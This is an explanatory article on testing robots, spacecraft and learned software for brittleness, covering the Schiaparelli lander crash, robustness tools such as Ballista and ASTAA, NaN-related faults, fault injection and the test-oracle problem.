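# Testing autonomous and learned software for brittleness

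## What is brittleness, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly when conditions differ, even slightly, from those it handles well. Engineers find it in robots, cars, aircraft systems and spacecraft, and more recently in programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. A brittle system may run for months without trouble and then fail on a number outside its expected range, or on a combination of ordinary circumstances that nobody had tested. Testing for brittleness means deliberately looking for such conditions before the system meets them in use. In an unusually well-documented case, a Mars lander crashed in 2016 because nobody had found such a condition in time.

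### The loss of Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission planned for 2020. The lander entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016, and its signal stopped 43 seconds before the expected touchdown. ESA's Inspector General chaired an independent inquiry. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reconstructs the descent almost second by second from the data the lander transmitted.

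The trouble began when the lander's parachute opened at a height of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander started to swing beneath it about two and a half times a second. This exceeded the maximum rotation rate that the lander's inertial measurement unit could measure, and the unit raised a "saturation" flag. The guidance software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up the measured rotation over time. While the flag was set, the software used the maximum rate as a constant, even though the lander was swinging back and forth. The project team believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted in Lakdawalla (2016). By the end of that time, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were hanging almost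 upside down.

For nearly a minute this had no visible effect. The lander steadied, dropped its heat shield on schedule and switched on a radar to measure the distance to the ground. The radar worked, but it measured along the lander's own axes, so the software had to convert the slant distance *r* into a height *h*, roughly by *h* = *r* cos θ, where θ is the computed angle from the vertical. When θ is 165 degrees, cos θ is about −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 km becomes a height of about −3.9 km, and no onboard check rejected negative altitudes.

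The software did compare the radar with the rotation sensor, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The designers had planned for a disagreement caused by a faulty radar, but not for one caused by a wrong orientation. Since the lander could not land without radar, they had programmed the software to use it anyway after a time limit. The negative height satisfied the condition for releasing the parachute, and the thrusters lit. The software was designed to switch them off when the sum of the craft's potential energy (from height) and kinetic energy (from speed) fell below a threshold, and the large negative height put the sum below it at once. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the thrusters stopped after 3 seconds instead of 30 and that the computer started the equipment meant for use on the ground. Schiaparelli was still 3.7 km up, and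 it hit the surface about 34 seconds later at about 540 km/h.

No part had broken. The rotation sensor measured a real motion, and software specialists who assisted the inquiry concluded that the flight software had performed as expected. They did find a sign error caused by an incomplete specification, but it didn't affect the outcome. The project's engineers had simulated many descents under varied conditions, but their model of the parachute left out the pulsing of the canopy's area, which investigators thought could by itself explain the swing. Some simulations produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, and nobody followed up with a worst-case study. After the supplier delivered the sensor, nobody tested how it behaved in saturation.

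Tolker-Nielsen adds that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other weaknesses would probably never have been discovered. A real descent to Mars is about as realistic as a test can get, yet Schiaparelli could have passed it with software that accepted a height below the ground.

### Brittleness and robustness

Engineers usually contrast brittleness with robustness, the degree to which a system functions correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) takes this definition from a standard engineering glossary. In a discussion of railways, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a stricter international standard, which refers to maintaining performance "under any circumstances", something no finite set of tests could establish. *Lost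 in Vagueness* (2025), on standards for the European Union's AI Act, offers a more workable approach, in which anyone who claims robustness has to state which output must stay stable, which changes it must withstand, and how much deviation is tolerable. Schiaparelli's designers had planned for a doubtful radar but not for a doubtful orientation, so calling the lander robust or brittle without saying "to what" would have told them little.

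There is less agreement about where brittleness starts. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) equates it with worse performance on inputs that depart from the training data. That fits learned software, but it excludes Schiaparelli, whose guidance was not trained, and doesn't distinguish a slow decline from a sudden one. *One year in a forest* (2026), which covers a year of robot navigation in subarctic woodland, distinguishes them by how error grows over time under a disturbance. Error grows slower than linearly in a robust system, linearly in a "sensitive" one, and faster than linearly in the worst of the fragile systems, some of which fail without warning. The difference matters for testing because any test near the system's limits will reveal a gradual decline, but even a test very close to a sudden failure may show no sign of it.

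Testers look for three forms of brittleness, each with its own methods. One is failure on an *exceptional value*, an input outside what the software expects, such as an out-of-range number, an empty object or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero). Hutchison and colleagues tested a robot that compared its speed with a limit. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so when the speed reading became NaN, the software never detected speeding and the robot accelerated indefinitely.

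Ordinary conditions can also cause a failure when they combine in an unusual way. The same group found a speed check that failed only when the vehicle drove fast in reverse. Speeds in reverse are negative numbers, and the programmers had compared the speed with the limit without removing the minus sign, so minus 20 counted as below a limit of 10.

In the remaining form of brittleness, a small change has a large effect. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) gives the example of an indicator that shows green when some quantity is above 50% and red otherwise, so a small fluctuation around 50% flips the output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, which fails because a database returns its columns differently even though the content is the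 same.

The forms of brittleness overlap in practice. Schiaparelli encountered an exceptional value, but the outcome also depended on whether a flag lasted 15 milliseconds or a second.

### Where brittleness comes from

The most common cause of brittleness in hand-written software is an unchecked assumption. Hutchison and colleagues list several from real robots, including that a configuration file is valid, that timestamps always increase, and that the stated size of a grid agrees with its height and width. One program started with both the sine and the cosine of an angle set to zero, which is impossible for any angle. Such assumptions hold for so long that programmers stop noticing them, and the code that depends on them doesn't handle the case where one fails.

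Thresholds are another source of brittleness. A program that releases a parachute below a certain height reduces a continuous quantity to a yes or no, so an error in the height has no effect until it changes the answer, and then it has its full effect. Brittleness can also come from branches, the alternative paths through a program, that ordinary use never reaches. About 5% of the faults that Hutchison and colleagues analysed appeared without any corrupted input. Most were configuration errors, such as a library call in a format that a newer version no longer accepted, and the group suspects that their tests had run code that the usual tests did not.

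Learned software has a different weakness because its developers show a model many examples and adjust its internal numbers until the outputs fit, instead of writing a rule for each case. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) points out that the training data then take the place of written requirements. If a moderately rare case is missing from the data, nothing specifies what the system will do when it occurs. People cannot reliably predict the response by intuition, because two scenes that look almost the same to a person may produce quite different responses from the model.

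Any flaw in the data carries over too. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) mentions image systems that appeared to tell American from Russian military equipment but were responding to how brightly lit the pictures were. It names no study, so the example serves better as an illustration than as evidence. Still, the mechanism is clear enough. Brightness predicted the right answer in the training pictures, and nothing in training penalised a model for relying on it.

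*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* sorts the ways conditions can drift from the training data into four types. The inputs may change while the task stays the same, as when a vision system trained in summer is used in snow. The same kinds of things may appear in different proportions. The right answer to a given input may change over time. Or an adversary may choose inputs to cause errors.

How much performance drops when conditions differ from training varies and has to be measured. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) reports that a learned mission coordinator trained on fires that always started at one point did very well in that setting but proved brittle when the starting point moved. Coordinators trained in normal weather also performed worse in hotter, drier and windier conditions, but still beat the two simpler methods used for comparison. In a region new to all the coordinators, the one trained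 on the easiest scenario did worse than both simpler methods, while those whose training included the hardest scenario did better. Scores under training conditions would not have predicted these differences.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes 11 accidents on public roads between 2018 and 2021 in which Tesla cars using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit stationary emergency vehicles. It attributes the accidents to the absence of such scenes from the training data. This explanation is plausible, but crash records alone cannot show what the training data contained.

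### Why ordinary testing misses it

Suppose that the *system under test*, the software or machine being tested, is a library function that sorts a list. The tester passes in a list and compares the result with the right answer. The function keeps no state from earlier calls, and its output doesn't affect the next input. Hutchison and colleagues name four properties that make an autonomous system harder to test than this.

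Such a system keeps internal state. For example, a robot builds a map as it moves, and its response to a sensor reading depends on that map. Of 133 faults the group could classify on this point, 74 appeared only after other messages had put the system into the necessary state or kept it running long enough for a bad value to take effect. The system also acts over time, so the right command can come too late. Its components exchange messages, and a fault may lie in how one component uses another's output, as it did when Schiaparelli's software combined a correct radar distance with an incorrect orientation. Finally, the system changes the world it then senses. When a car steers left, its next camera image is different. A tester therefore cannot simply alter a recorded drive and play it back, because the rest of the recording still shows the consequences of the old steering.

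For these reasons the unit of testing is a *scenario*, a described situation in which the system runs, including its surroundings, the other actors and the task. The quantities that a tester can vary in it, such as an obstacle's position or the wind speed, are *scenario parameters*. The *operational design domain* is the full range of conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate, such as pavements in daylight for a delivery robot. Each run also needs a *test oracle*, the rule or procedure that decides whether it passed. An oracle can be as simple as "altitude is never negative", which would have caught Schiaparelli's error in any test that reproduced the saturation. The inquiry recommended building that check into the flight software.

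Field tests of a vehicle or robot are realistic, but the tester has to wait for the right conditions to occur. A fleet can need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to meet rare failures by chance, and the tester cannot produce rain, glare and a stalled lorry on demand. *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that testers usually cannot recreate field conditions, so they cannot test a new version of the software in the situation where the old one failed. Some systems are also nondeterministic, which means they give different results when what appears to be the same test is repeated. Koopman and Wagner describe engineers who had to "trick" a robot into showing a behaviour again.

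Both men report that deliberately feeding corrupted data into autonomous systems commonly exposes defects that extensive field testing had missed. They are describing their own experience with a method they develop. Hutchison and colleagues, a group that includes both men, concede that they cannot use their own data to compare the method with traditional testing.

A fixed list of test cases avoids the waiting, but it always covers only a tiny fraction of the possible conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, adversaries and teammates at billions to trillions. Even ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion. Running the same case repeatedly shows how much the result varies under those conditions, but it doesn't test any others. Code coverage,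 the share of a program's code that the tests execute, is not enough either, because the line that compared NaN with a speed limit ran without error every time.

Testers of ordinary machinery can't try every combination of conditions either, but they can usually assume that a machine that passes one test would also pass under similar conditions. Suppose a vehicle stops 2 metres short of an obstacle, and moving the obstacle by 1 metre changes that gap by at most half a metre. The gap can't close unless the obstacle moves at least 4 metres, so the one test covers every position within that distance. This reasoning works only if there is a limit on how fast the outcome can change. At a threshold there is no such limit, and for a learned component the limit may be unknown or too large to be useful. The Department of Defense lists sensitivity to small changes among the factors that make adequate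 test coverage harder to achieve.

A list of test cases also reflects what its writers consider plausible. Hutchison and colleagues reported a fault that could send a robot arm to an unbounded negative angle, far enough to strike the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible and did not fix the fault. A few weeks later they accidentally triggered it on the real robot, badly damaging the expensive tool at the end of the arm, and then they fixed it.

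## What happens when software receives values it was not built for?

Testers found the robot-arm fault with a tool that put an absurd value into the software's inputs and recorded what happened. This is *robustness testing*, one kind of *fault injection*, in which testers deliberately introduce errors, such as corrupted data or a failed sensor, to see how a system responds. The tool grew out of Ballista, a Carnegie Mellon University project that tested operating systems in the 1990s. Operating systems are easier to test than robots, and the method is easiest to understand when applied to them.

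### Ballista and its dictionary of values

Most tests compare a function's output with the right answer, so the tester has to know what the function is for. In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) wanted to test software that comes without source code or a full specification, so they required only that a function neither crash nor hang. They could then ignore a function's purpose and choose test inputs by type alone, such as whole numbers, text or open files.

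Each type had a short list of test values. The list for whole numbers had 0, 1, −1, the largest number the type can hold, and selected powers of two with the numbers just above and below them. The list for memory addresses had the null address, which points nowhere, and the address of memory the program had already released. The list for files had one open only for reading, an empty one, and one deleted after the program had opened it. A few lines of code created each file before the test and removed it afterwards, so a single call could test a function in a situation that would normally take several calls to reach. Twenty types and 190 values were enough to test 233 operating-system functions.

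Ballista then combined the values. For example, the function `read` takes a file, a block of memory to read into and a length. The lists for these had 13, 15 and 16 values, which makes 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 test cases. For the seven functions with more than 5,000 combinations, Ballista sampled 5,000. In a comparison, the failure rates from sampling were within one percentage point of those from exhaustive testing.

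The lists include ordinary values because an exceptional value that a function handles properly can hide one that it doesn't. In several systems, a request to `write` zero bytes returns normally whatever the other inputs are, even if the memory address is null. If the call specifies an ordinary number of bytes, the same null address crashes the program. A test made up entirely of exceptional values would have missed this crash.

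The group graded the failures on a scale that Koopman, Sung and colleagues had defined shortly before in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*. The initials of its five grades spell CRASH.

| Grade | What happens |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole operating system crashes or hangs |
| Restart | The program that called the function hangs |
| Abort | The program that called the function terminates abnormally |
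| Silent | The function reports no error when it should have |
| Hindering | The function reports an error unrelated to the real problem |

A tool can detect the first three grades of failure with a timer and a query to the operating system. To recognise a Silent or Hindering failure, it would need information about what the function should have returned. Ballista worked without this information, so it found neither kind, and a function with no recorded failures may still have accepted invalid values and returned a wrong answer.

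Few functions had a clean record anyway. On the ten Unix-type systems that Kropp and colleagues tested, between 37% and 58% of the functions came through without a failure. To compare systems, they calculated the share of failed tests for each function and averaged the shares:

*R* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of functions, and function *i* failed *f*ᵢ of its *n*ᵢ tests. Averaging this way prevents a function with thousands of combinations from outweighing one with ten. *R* ranged from 9.99% to 22.69%, and three of the ten systems had a function that crashed the entire machine. The project eventually tested 30 systems, including Windows 95 through XP. Hutchison and colleagues report that most of them had failure rates above 10% and that the project found 57 functions that could crash an operating system with a single call.

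These rates don't measure the chance of a crash in daily use, because the formula treats all functions as equally important and the tests give every listed value equal weight. They also don't measure the number of defects, since one missing check can make hundreds of combinations fail. Some of the failures are debatable too. For example, `longjmp`, which jumps to an address the program supplies, failed every test on one system, but the standard doesn't require it to survive a bad address.

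### Dictionaries and random input

The older alternative is *fuzzing*, which in its simplest form feeds a program random data. It needs no list of values, but it can take a very long time to produce a particular one. A random 32-bit number is zero about once in 4.3 billion tries, while zero is among the first values on Ballista's list.

Random testing also makes failures harder to explain. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening* describes CRASHME, a public test suite that could disable many operating systems but didn't show exactly why they had failed. Ballista's programmers could extract a failing case into a short program, which reproduced the failure in essentially every case they checked. The exceptions were mostly full system crashes, some of which seemed to need two or three calls in succession.

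A dictionary, however, holds only the values that experienced programmers expect to cause trouble. If software fails for a narrow range of ordinary numbers, a dictionary probably won't include them, but a fuzzer has a chance of generating one.

### Why a robot needs a different method

Ballista sets up a situation, makes one call, records the result and restores the system for the next test. A robot's components, however, mostly exchange messages while the robot runs. If a strange message arrives on its own, the component receiving it may discard it because the component is still waiting for start-up messages.

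Even after the robot has started, a tester who replaces its sensor readings with invented ones removes the feedback it steers by. The robot may then fail for that reason alone, so the tester can't tell whether the exceptional value caused the failure.

Hutchison and colleagues solved this by letting the robot run normally and altering some of the messages in transit between its components. They called their tool Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA).

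### How ASTAA works

A person first writes a test specification, mostly from the system's documentation. It describes the messages and their fields, the steps for starting and stopping the system, and the system's *invariants*, which are properties that must hold throughout a run, such as "the robot does not move while the emergency stop is engaged".

From this specification and a dictionary of exceptional values, ASTAA generates test cases automatically. Each one is a list of rules of the following form:

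> For all messages of type *A* on channel *X* between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, set field *f* to value *v*.

For example, a rule might set the forward speed to NaN in every wheel-sensor message between 12.0 and 12.5 seconds. ASTAA picks the times at random and chooses the value from the dictionary based on the field's type, as Ballista did.

During the run, ASTAA relays messages between components and changes only those that match a rule, so the robot completes its own start-up and the tester doesn't have to imitate it. The robot also moves through different states as it performs its task, and injecting bad values at random times spreads them across those states. The ordinary messages that follow keep the software working, so it eventually uses a bad value that it has stored. A monitor meanwhile checks for crashes, hangs and broken invariants.

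Repeating a test case may not repeat the failure, because timing and sensor noise differ from run to run. ASTAA therefore logs every message, altered or not. If the software can be replayed from a log, ASTAA looks for the smallest log that still causes the failure. It uses *delta debugging*, which deletes part of the log, replays the rest and keeps the deletion if the failure still occurs, until nothing more can be deleted without losing the failure. A learning algorithm then varies the fields in the remaining messages to find out which fields matter and what values they must have to cause the failure.

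Replay works only for components whose output doesn't affect their later input, such as a route planner tested on its own. This is less limiting than it seems, because testing parts of systems separately revealed more than half of the project's faults. Intercepting messages on a live system is laborious, because the tester has to reroute the network so that all the relevant traffic passes through the tool. When this was impractical, the team inserted invented messages between the real ones. That is easier, but it doesn't let the tester corrupt one field of a real message while keeping the feedback the robot needs in the other fields.

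The testers often left timestamps and sequence numbers unchanged because corrupting them usually made the software reject the message at once, and this trivial fault hid more serious ones. But leaving them unchanged can miss timing faults. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) lists clocks that jump or run backwards among the problems that robustness testing finds, along with arrays that are too small and software that fails to reject old data.

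### What the faults had in common

Over five years the group applied ASTAA to 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and land, sea and air vehicles. Confidentiality agreements kept some results private, so the published analysis covers more than 150 faults from 11 projects. Three authors classified the faults independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

Of the 133 faults, 74 appeared only when other messages were also sent. Of those, 36 needed start-up messages, 14 needed further messages after the bad value, and 24 needed both. A tool that sent isolated messages to an idle robot would probably have missed most of these 74.

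The corruption was usually simple. A single bad value in a single field triggered 42% of the faults, and another 22% needed several bad fields in one message. Only 12 faults, or 8%, required the tool to inject bad data more than once. The group had built ASTAA to find long, complicated sequences and was surprised by how few faults required them.

Yet when the group reduced failing logs to their essentials, the fault often depended on as many as 10 to 14 fields having particular values. The two findings are compatible because a fault can depend on many fields even when a tester has to change only one to trigger it. Suppose a planner crashes when a goal coordinate is NaN, but only if the vehicle is in automatic mode, the map has loaded, the route has at least two points, and ten other fields have the required values. The crash depends on 14 fields, but a normal message already has the required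 values in 13 of them.

This is why intercepting messages works much better than inventing them. Suppose ASTAA picks one of those 14 fields at random and gives it one of ten dictionary values, only one of which causes the crash. It will succeed about once in 140 attempts. A tool that built the whole message from scratch, with a one-in-ten chance of getting each field right, would succeed about once in 10¹⁴ attempts.

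Hutchison and colleagues conclude that inputs so close to normal ones are likely to occur in actual use. The robot arm case supports this conclusion, but the number of altered fields doesn't measure how often an input occurs. A field might become NaN every day or never, depending on the component that fills it. The percentages also describe only the faults that ASTAA found, and a tool that makes a few random alterations per run is much more likely to find faults that need one alteration than faults that need five.

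Most of the systems were between laboratory validation and a prototype demonstration, so finished products might have fewer such faults, although the group also found some in mature libraries. Outsiders cannot inspect the tool, and all the results date from before 2018. The study is good evidence that serious robots of that period contained many faults of this kind, but it doesn't show how common they are in robots now. It also didn't compare methods, so we don't know whether another would have found the faults with less effort.

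### A speed check that never fires

The robot that accelerated without limit when its speed reading became NaN shows how small such a fault can be. Its speed check amounted to this:

```
if speed > limit:
    slow_down()
```

A programmer could also have written it like this:

```
if not (speed <= limit):
    slow_down()
```

For every ordinary number, the two versions do the same thing. At a speed of 12 and a limit of 10, "12 > 10" is true and "12 ≤ 10" is false, so both slow the robot down. With NaN, the first version does not slow the robot, because "NaN > 10" is false. In the second, "NaN ≤ 10" is also false, but the word "not" turns it into true, so the robot slows down. The first version acts only when the comparison shows that the robot is too fast, while the second acts unless the comparison shows that the speed is acceptable.

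NaN also spreads, because almost any arithmetic involving it gives NaN again. Suppose the software smooths its speed readings:

```
smoothed = 0.9 * smoothed + 0.1 * speed
```

After one NaN reading, `smoothed` stays NaN even if every later reading is correct, so one bad message can disable the first speed check for the rest of the run. Some faults need follow-on messages because the bad value has to pass through a filter like this one before it has a visible effect.

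The rewritten comparison would still pass the vehicle that sped in reverse, because −20 is below 10. Someone must also decide what the machine should do when its speed is unknown, and stopping suits a ground vehicle better than a helicopter.

Very large numbers cause different trouble. Robots often bring an angle into the usual range by repeatedly subtracting a full turn:

```
while angle > pi:
    angle = angle - 2 * pi
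```

Repeatedly subtracting 6.28 works for an angle of 7 or 70. But near 10¹⁷, the standard 64-bit format for such numbers can represent only multiples of 16. Subtracting 6.28 and rounding gives the original number back, so the loop never ends. One of the tested systems had a loop like this and hung when given a large enough angle. In another test, according to Koopman, an infinite joint angle set a robot "wind-milling" dangerously.

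Simple checks on incoming values would have prevented most of the faults in the 2018 study.

### Can the whole system produce the bad value?

A component may crash on a strange input that the rest of the robot never sends it. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues check for this by finding a fault inside a component, where tests run quickly, and then looking for an input to the whole system that triggers it. They demonstrated the method on Husky, a wheeled rover that plans and follows its own path.

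They began with ASTAA-style tests of the rover's navigation component, using a recording of a few thousand messages, and found a case that made it crash. Delta debugging reduced the recording to one message, an update to the map. By varying the message's fields, they found that the component crashed when the product of the update's *x* and *y* values was negative or very large. This general rule is more useful than the original failing case, because the outside world might never produce that exact case but could still produce another that fits the rule.

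The group next looked for outside inputs that affect *x* and *y* by varying the inputs and comparing the resulting values with those from runs in which the inputs stayed fixed. The inputs that mattered included the rover's measured velocity and the destination it received. The comparison didn't show how these inputs affected the values, so the group used an optimisation algorithm to adjust them over repeated runs and bring the internal values closer to the crash rule. The group found that the rover's navigation crashed when the destination lay in a strip along the lower part of the map, with *x* between −100 and 100 and *y* between −100 and −80.

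These are ordinary coordinates, so a dictionary of exceptional values would not contain them. The group estimates that random testing would need about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the strip, even if the tester already knew which inputs to vary. If each test hits with probability *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9, so *p* is about 1 in 26,000.

Katz and colleagues explain in a footnote that Husky's software normally ignores the map-update message and uses a complete map instead. They modified the code to use the updates, and nobody could trigger the crash from outside in the original version. The example therefore shows how the method works, but it didn't uncover a danger in the rover as supplied.

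Only a successful search settles the argument with the developer, because an algorithm that finds nothing may have missed the right combination. Even a correct claim that the rest of the system never sends a certain value can become false when someone changes the system. Kropp and colleagues cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, which could not handle the different flight conditions.

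### Newer work on robots and cars

Interception has since become easier because many robots use ROS (Robot Operating System), an open-source framework in which components publish messages on named channels. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes the method for an autonomous racing car's software. The testers configure the components to publish on renamed channels. A separate module copies each message back to the original channel and alters only the part that the tester has specified, so the other components run as usual. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses a similar module to corrupt, delay or drop messages from cameras and lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) at random. It creates these errors to try out a diagnostic assistant, so it tests the assistant more than the robot. Others now inject similar faults into the tools that language-model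 agents use.

Much recent work on cars has moved from impossible values to data that look valid but are wrong. *FaultGene* (2026) delays the timestamps on sensor data and shifts the assumed position and angle of a sensor, as if someone had knocked it out of alignment. A check for NaN would catch neither fault. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injects camera and lidar faults into Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo combines data from both sensors, so these tests can show whether one makes up for errors in the other.

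*FaultGene* also flips single bits inside the processors while the driving software runs. The effect depends heavily on which bit is flipped. In the usual format for decimal numbers, flipping the lowest bit of 1.5 barely changes it, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into NaN. Hardware errors, as well as programmers' mistakes, can therefore produce exceptional values.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides an open toolkit for simulating faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. It covers hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, and combinations of them. Faults can last for a run of consecutive frames, and most come in four strengths from mild to extreme, so testers can see whether performance declines gradually or collapses between one level and the next. But many of the levels are the designers' own estimates,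 so coping with the toolkit's "severe" fog does not necessarily show that a car can cope with any measured density of real fog.

Exceptional inputs still receive little attention in robotics research. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, found 41 papers on testing in the field but only eight on fuzzing and none on boundary value analysis, the textbook practice of testing just inside and just outside a limit.

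### Valid commands at the wrong moment

A value can also be valid but arrive when the software can't handle it. An observation satellite, for instance, should not fire its thrusters while its camera lens is uncovered, even if the command is correct. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues tested for such failures on Dala, an experimental planetary rover at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. They focused on the lowest layer of its software, which controls the hardware and is supposed to refuse or interrupt any activity that would be unsafe at that moment.

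The group wrote a script for a typical mission, in which the rover drove to set points, took photographs and communicated with an orbiter. They made 300 altered versions by randomly deleting, adding or reordering requests. Seven were so obviously faulty that the layer above rejected them. The group ran the other 293 on a simulated rover with three versions of the low-level software and checked the records against 21 safety properties. One property was that a module must finish initialising before it carries out any other request.

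The established version of the software behaved correctly in 74.1% of the runs. It had no protection for two of the four families of properties and never enforced them. A preliminary version, built with a method that uses formal models, behaved correctly in 72.7% of the runs. It was supposed to enforce one of those two families, but its developers had accidentally left out the relevant part of the model, and the tests exposed the omission.

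The improved version reached 95.9%, with 12 bad runs. Powell and colleagues concluded that in 11 of them the rover had behaved correctly and the test result was wrong, because messages observed from outside can appear in a different order from the events inside. The remaining run was a real hang. The developers had mathematically proved properties of their model, but because of a defect in the program that translated the model into code, the rover's code did not quite match the model.

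Drones raise the same problem, since the effect of a command depends on the flight mode. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) applies fuzzing to changes of mode and state in a drone control system. Of the 11 cases it reported, inspection showed that seven were real faults in how the system handled modes and states, one was a fault in PX4, the open-source autopilot underneath, and three were false alarms.

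In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to search PX4 and another open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, for logic errors. The models read selected parts of the code, proposed possible flaws, wrote tests for them and examined the flight logs. The group then checked the results by hand and confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws.

In one case, an operator changes the drone's recorded home altitude during a flight. The drone's autopilot, PX4, calculates the height of the next waypoint from the home altitude, but after the change it keeps steering towards the old height while checking for arrival at the new one. The drone never registers that it has arrived, so it circles indefinitely. Every value it receives is valid and no program crashes, so a monitor that checks only for crashes and hangs would record a normal flight.

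## How does a tester know that a run has failed?

A test tool can run thousands of altered missions overnight, far more than anyone could watch, so a program has to identify the ones that failed. A sorting function is easy to test this way, because a few lines of code can check that a list is in order. To catch the drone that circled indefinitely, someone would have to write a rule such as "the drone reaches each waypoint within a reasonable time" and decide how long is reasonable.

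The difficulty of telling whether a run has failed is called the *oracle problem*. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), which describes testing at Meta, explains that a program can generate test inputs automatically, but judging the results requires knowing both the intended and the actual behaviour. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved for simulated driving.

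Driving is especially hard to judge because a situation rarely has one correct response. A car can pass close to a parked van, leave it more room, or wait behind it, so the oracle has to define a range of acceptable behaviour. In *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that this makes the oracle safety-critical, since a dangerous system can pass if the range is wrong. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) found that existing oracles can rank the same driving systems very differently.

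### Crashes and hangs

The easiest oracle to apply is the one Ballista used, which fails a run if a program crashes or stops responding. These failures account for 100 of the faults in the ASTAA data, or about 69%.

That percentage overstates how well the method works. Some of the robots had no written safety specification, so ASTAA could check them only for crashes and hangs. Hutchison and colleagues report that in one system with a specification, 64% of the faults violated it without causing a crash or a hang. *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models* (2019) likewise says that in the models engineers use to design control software, most violations of functional requirements don't cause a crash.

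A software crash can also be less dangerous than a failure that leaves the software running, because a vehicle whose software aborts may stop, while one that exceeds its speed limit near people keeps going.

### Limits and rules

The tester needs invariants to catch failures of the second kind. The simplest ones limit a single quantity, such as a speed, a joint angle or the time between messages. If the documentation gives no limit, the tester can sometimes estimate one from normal runs. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues suggest failing a run if the gap between two messages is more than three times the longest normal gap. They found potential infinite loops in a ground vehicle's software by investigating violations of an estimated limit.

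Even a speed limit is easy to check incorrectly. In the drone autopilot ArduPilot, the group found runs with no injected fault in which the speed along each axis was within the limit but the drone's actual speed was not. For example, a drone moving north at 8 m/s and east at 8 m/s passes two separate checks against a limit of 10 m/s, but its actual speed is √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3 m/s. An oracle that fails a run only when "speed > limit" will also pass a run in which the speed is NaN, because any such comparison with NaN is false, which is also why the robot's own check never triggered.

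More complex invariants relate several quantities or involve time. Hutchison and colleagues give the example that when a robot's motors are on, its fans should never be off for more than 10 seconds. A monitor can check this with a timer:

```
if motors_on and not fans_on:
    timer = timer + time_since_last_check
else:
    timer = 0
if timer > 10:
    fail_the_run()
```

If the fans start 8 seconds after the motors, the timer reaches 8 and returns to zero, so the run passes. If the fans start 12 seconds after the motors, the run fails just after the tenth second. Neither limit alone could express this, because "motors on" and "fans off" are both acceptable states.

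The code also shows what the English sentence doesn't settle. A robot that switches its motors off for an instant every 9 seconds would pass without ever using its fans, even though the motors might overheat. If the fans' status messages stop arriving, the programmer must decide whether the monitor should keep using the last value or fail the run.

Invariants can reveal many more faults. The ground vehicle's software was the only proprietary system in the 2021 study with a concrete safety specification. Testers needed invariants to find 22 of its 27 faults, and 11 of those 22 required complex invariants. The same team produced this figure and the earlier 64%, possibly from some of the same tests, so neither independently confirms the other. In four open-source systems, where the testers took their rules from online documentation, they needed invariants for only 9 of 34 faults. The team counted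 those faults by scenario and altered field, so one defect may appear several times. The difference is still consistent with a fuller specification letting testers catch more faults.

Most of the more than 25 systems the team had tested by then had no testable safety specification. Testers can partly make up for this by inferring rules themselves. In the 2018 data, such rules exposed 19 faults. The developers fixed most of these faults, which suggests that the developers accepted the rules as fair.

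Language models can now write such checks. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of this work, classifies the oracles by the source of their authority, which may be a specification, a person, an earlier version of the software or the code itself. An oracle derived from the code is the least useful for finding an existing fault, because it may treat the faulty behaviour as correct.

### Comparing two runs

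*Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between two runs, so the tester does not need to know the right answer to either. Suppose a navigation program finds the fastest route between two towns. The tester may not know which route is fastest, but forbidding toll roads cannot make it faster. If the program returns a faster route with tolls forbidden, at least one of its answers is wrong.

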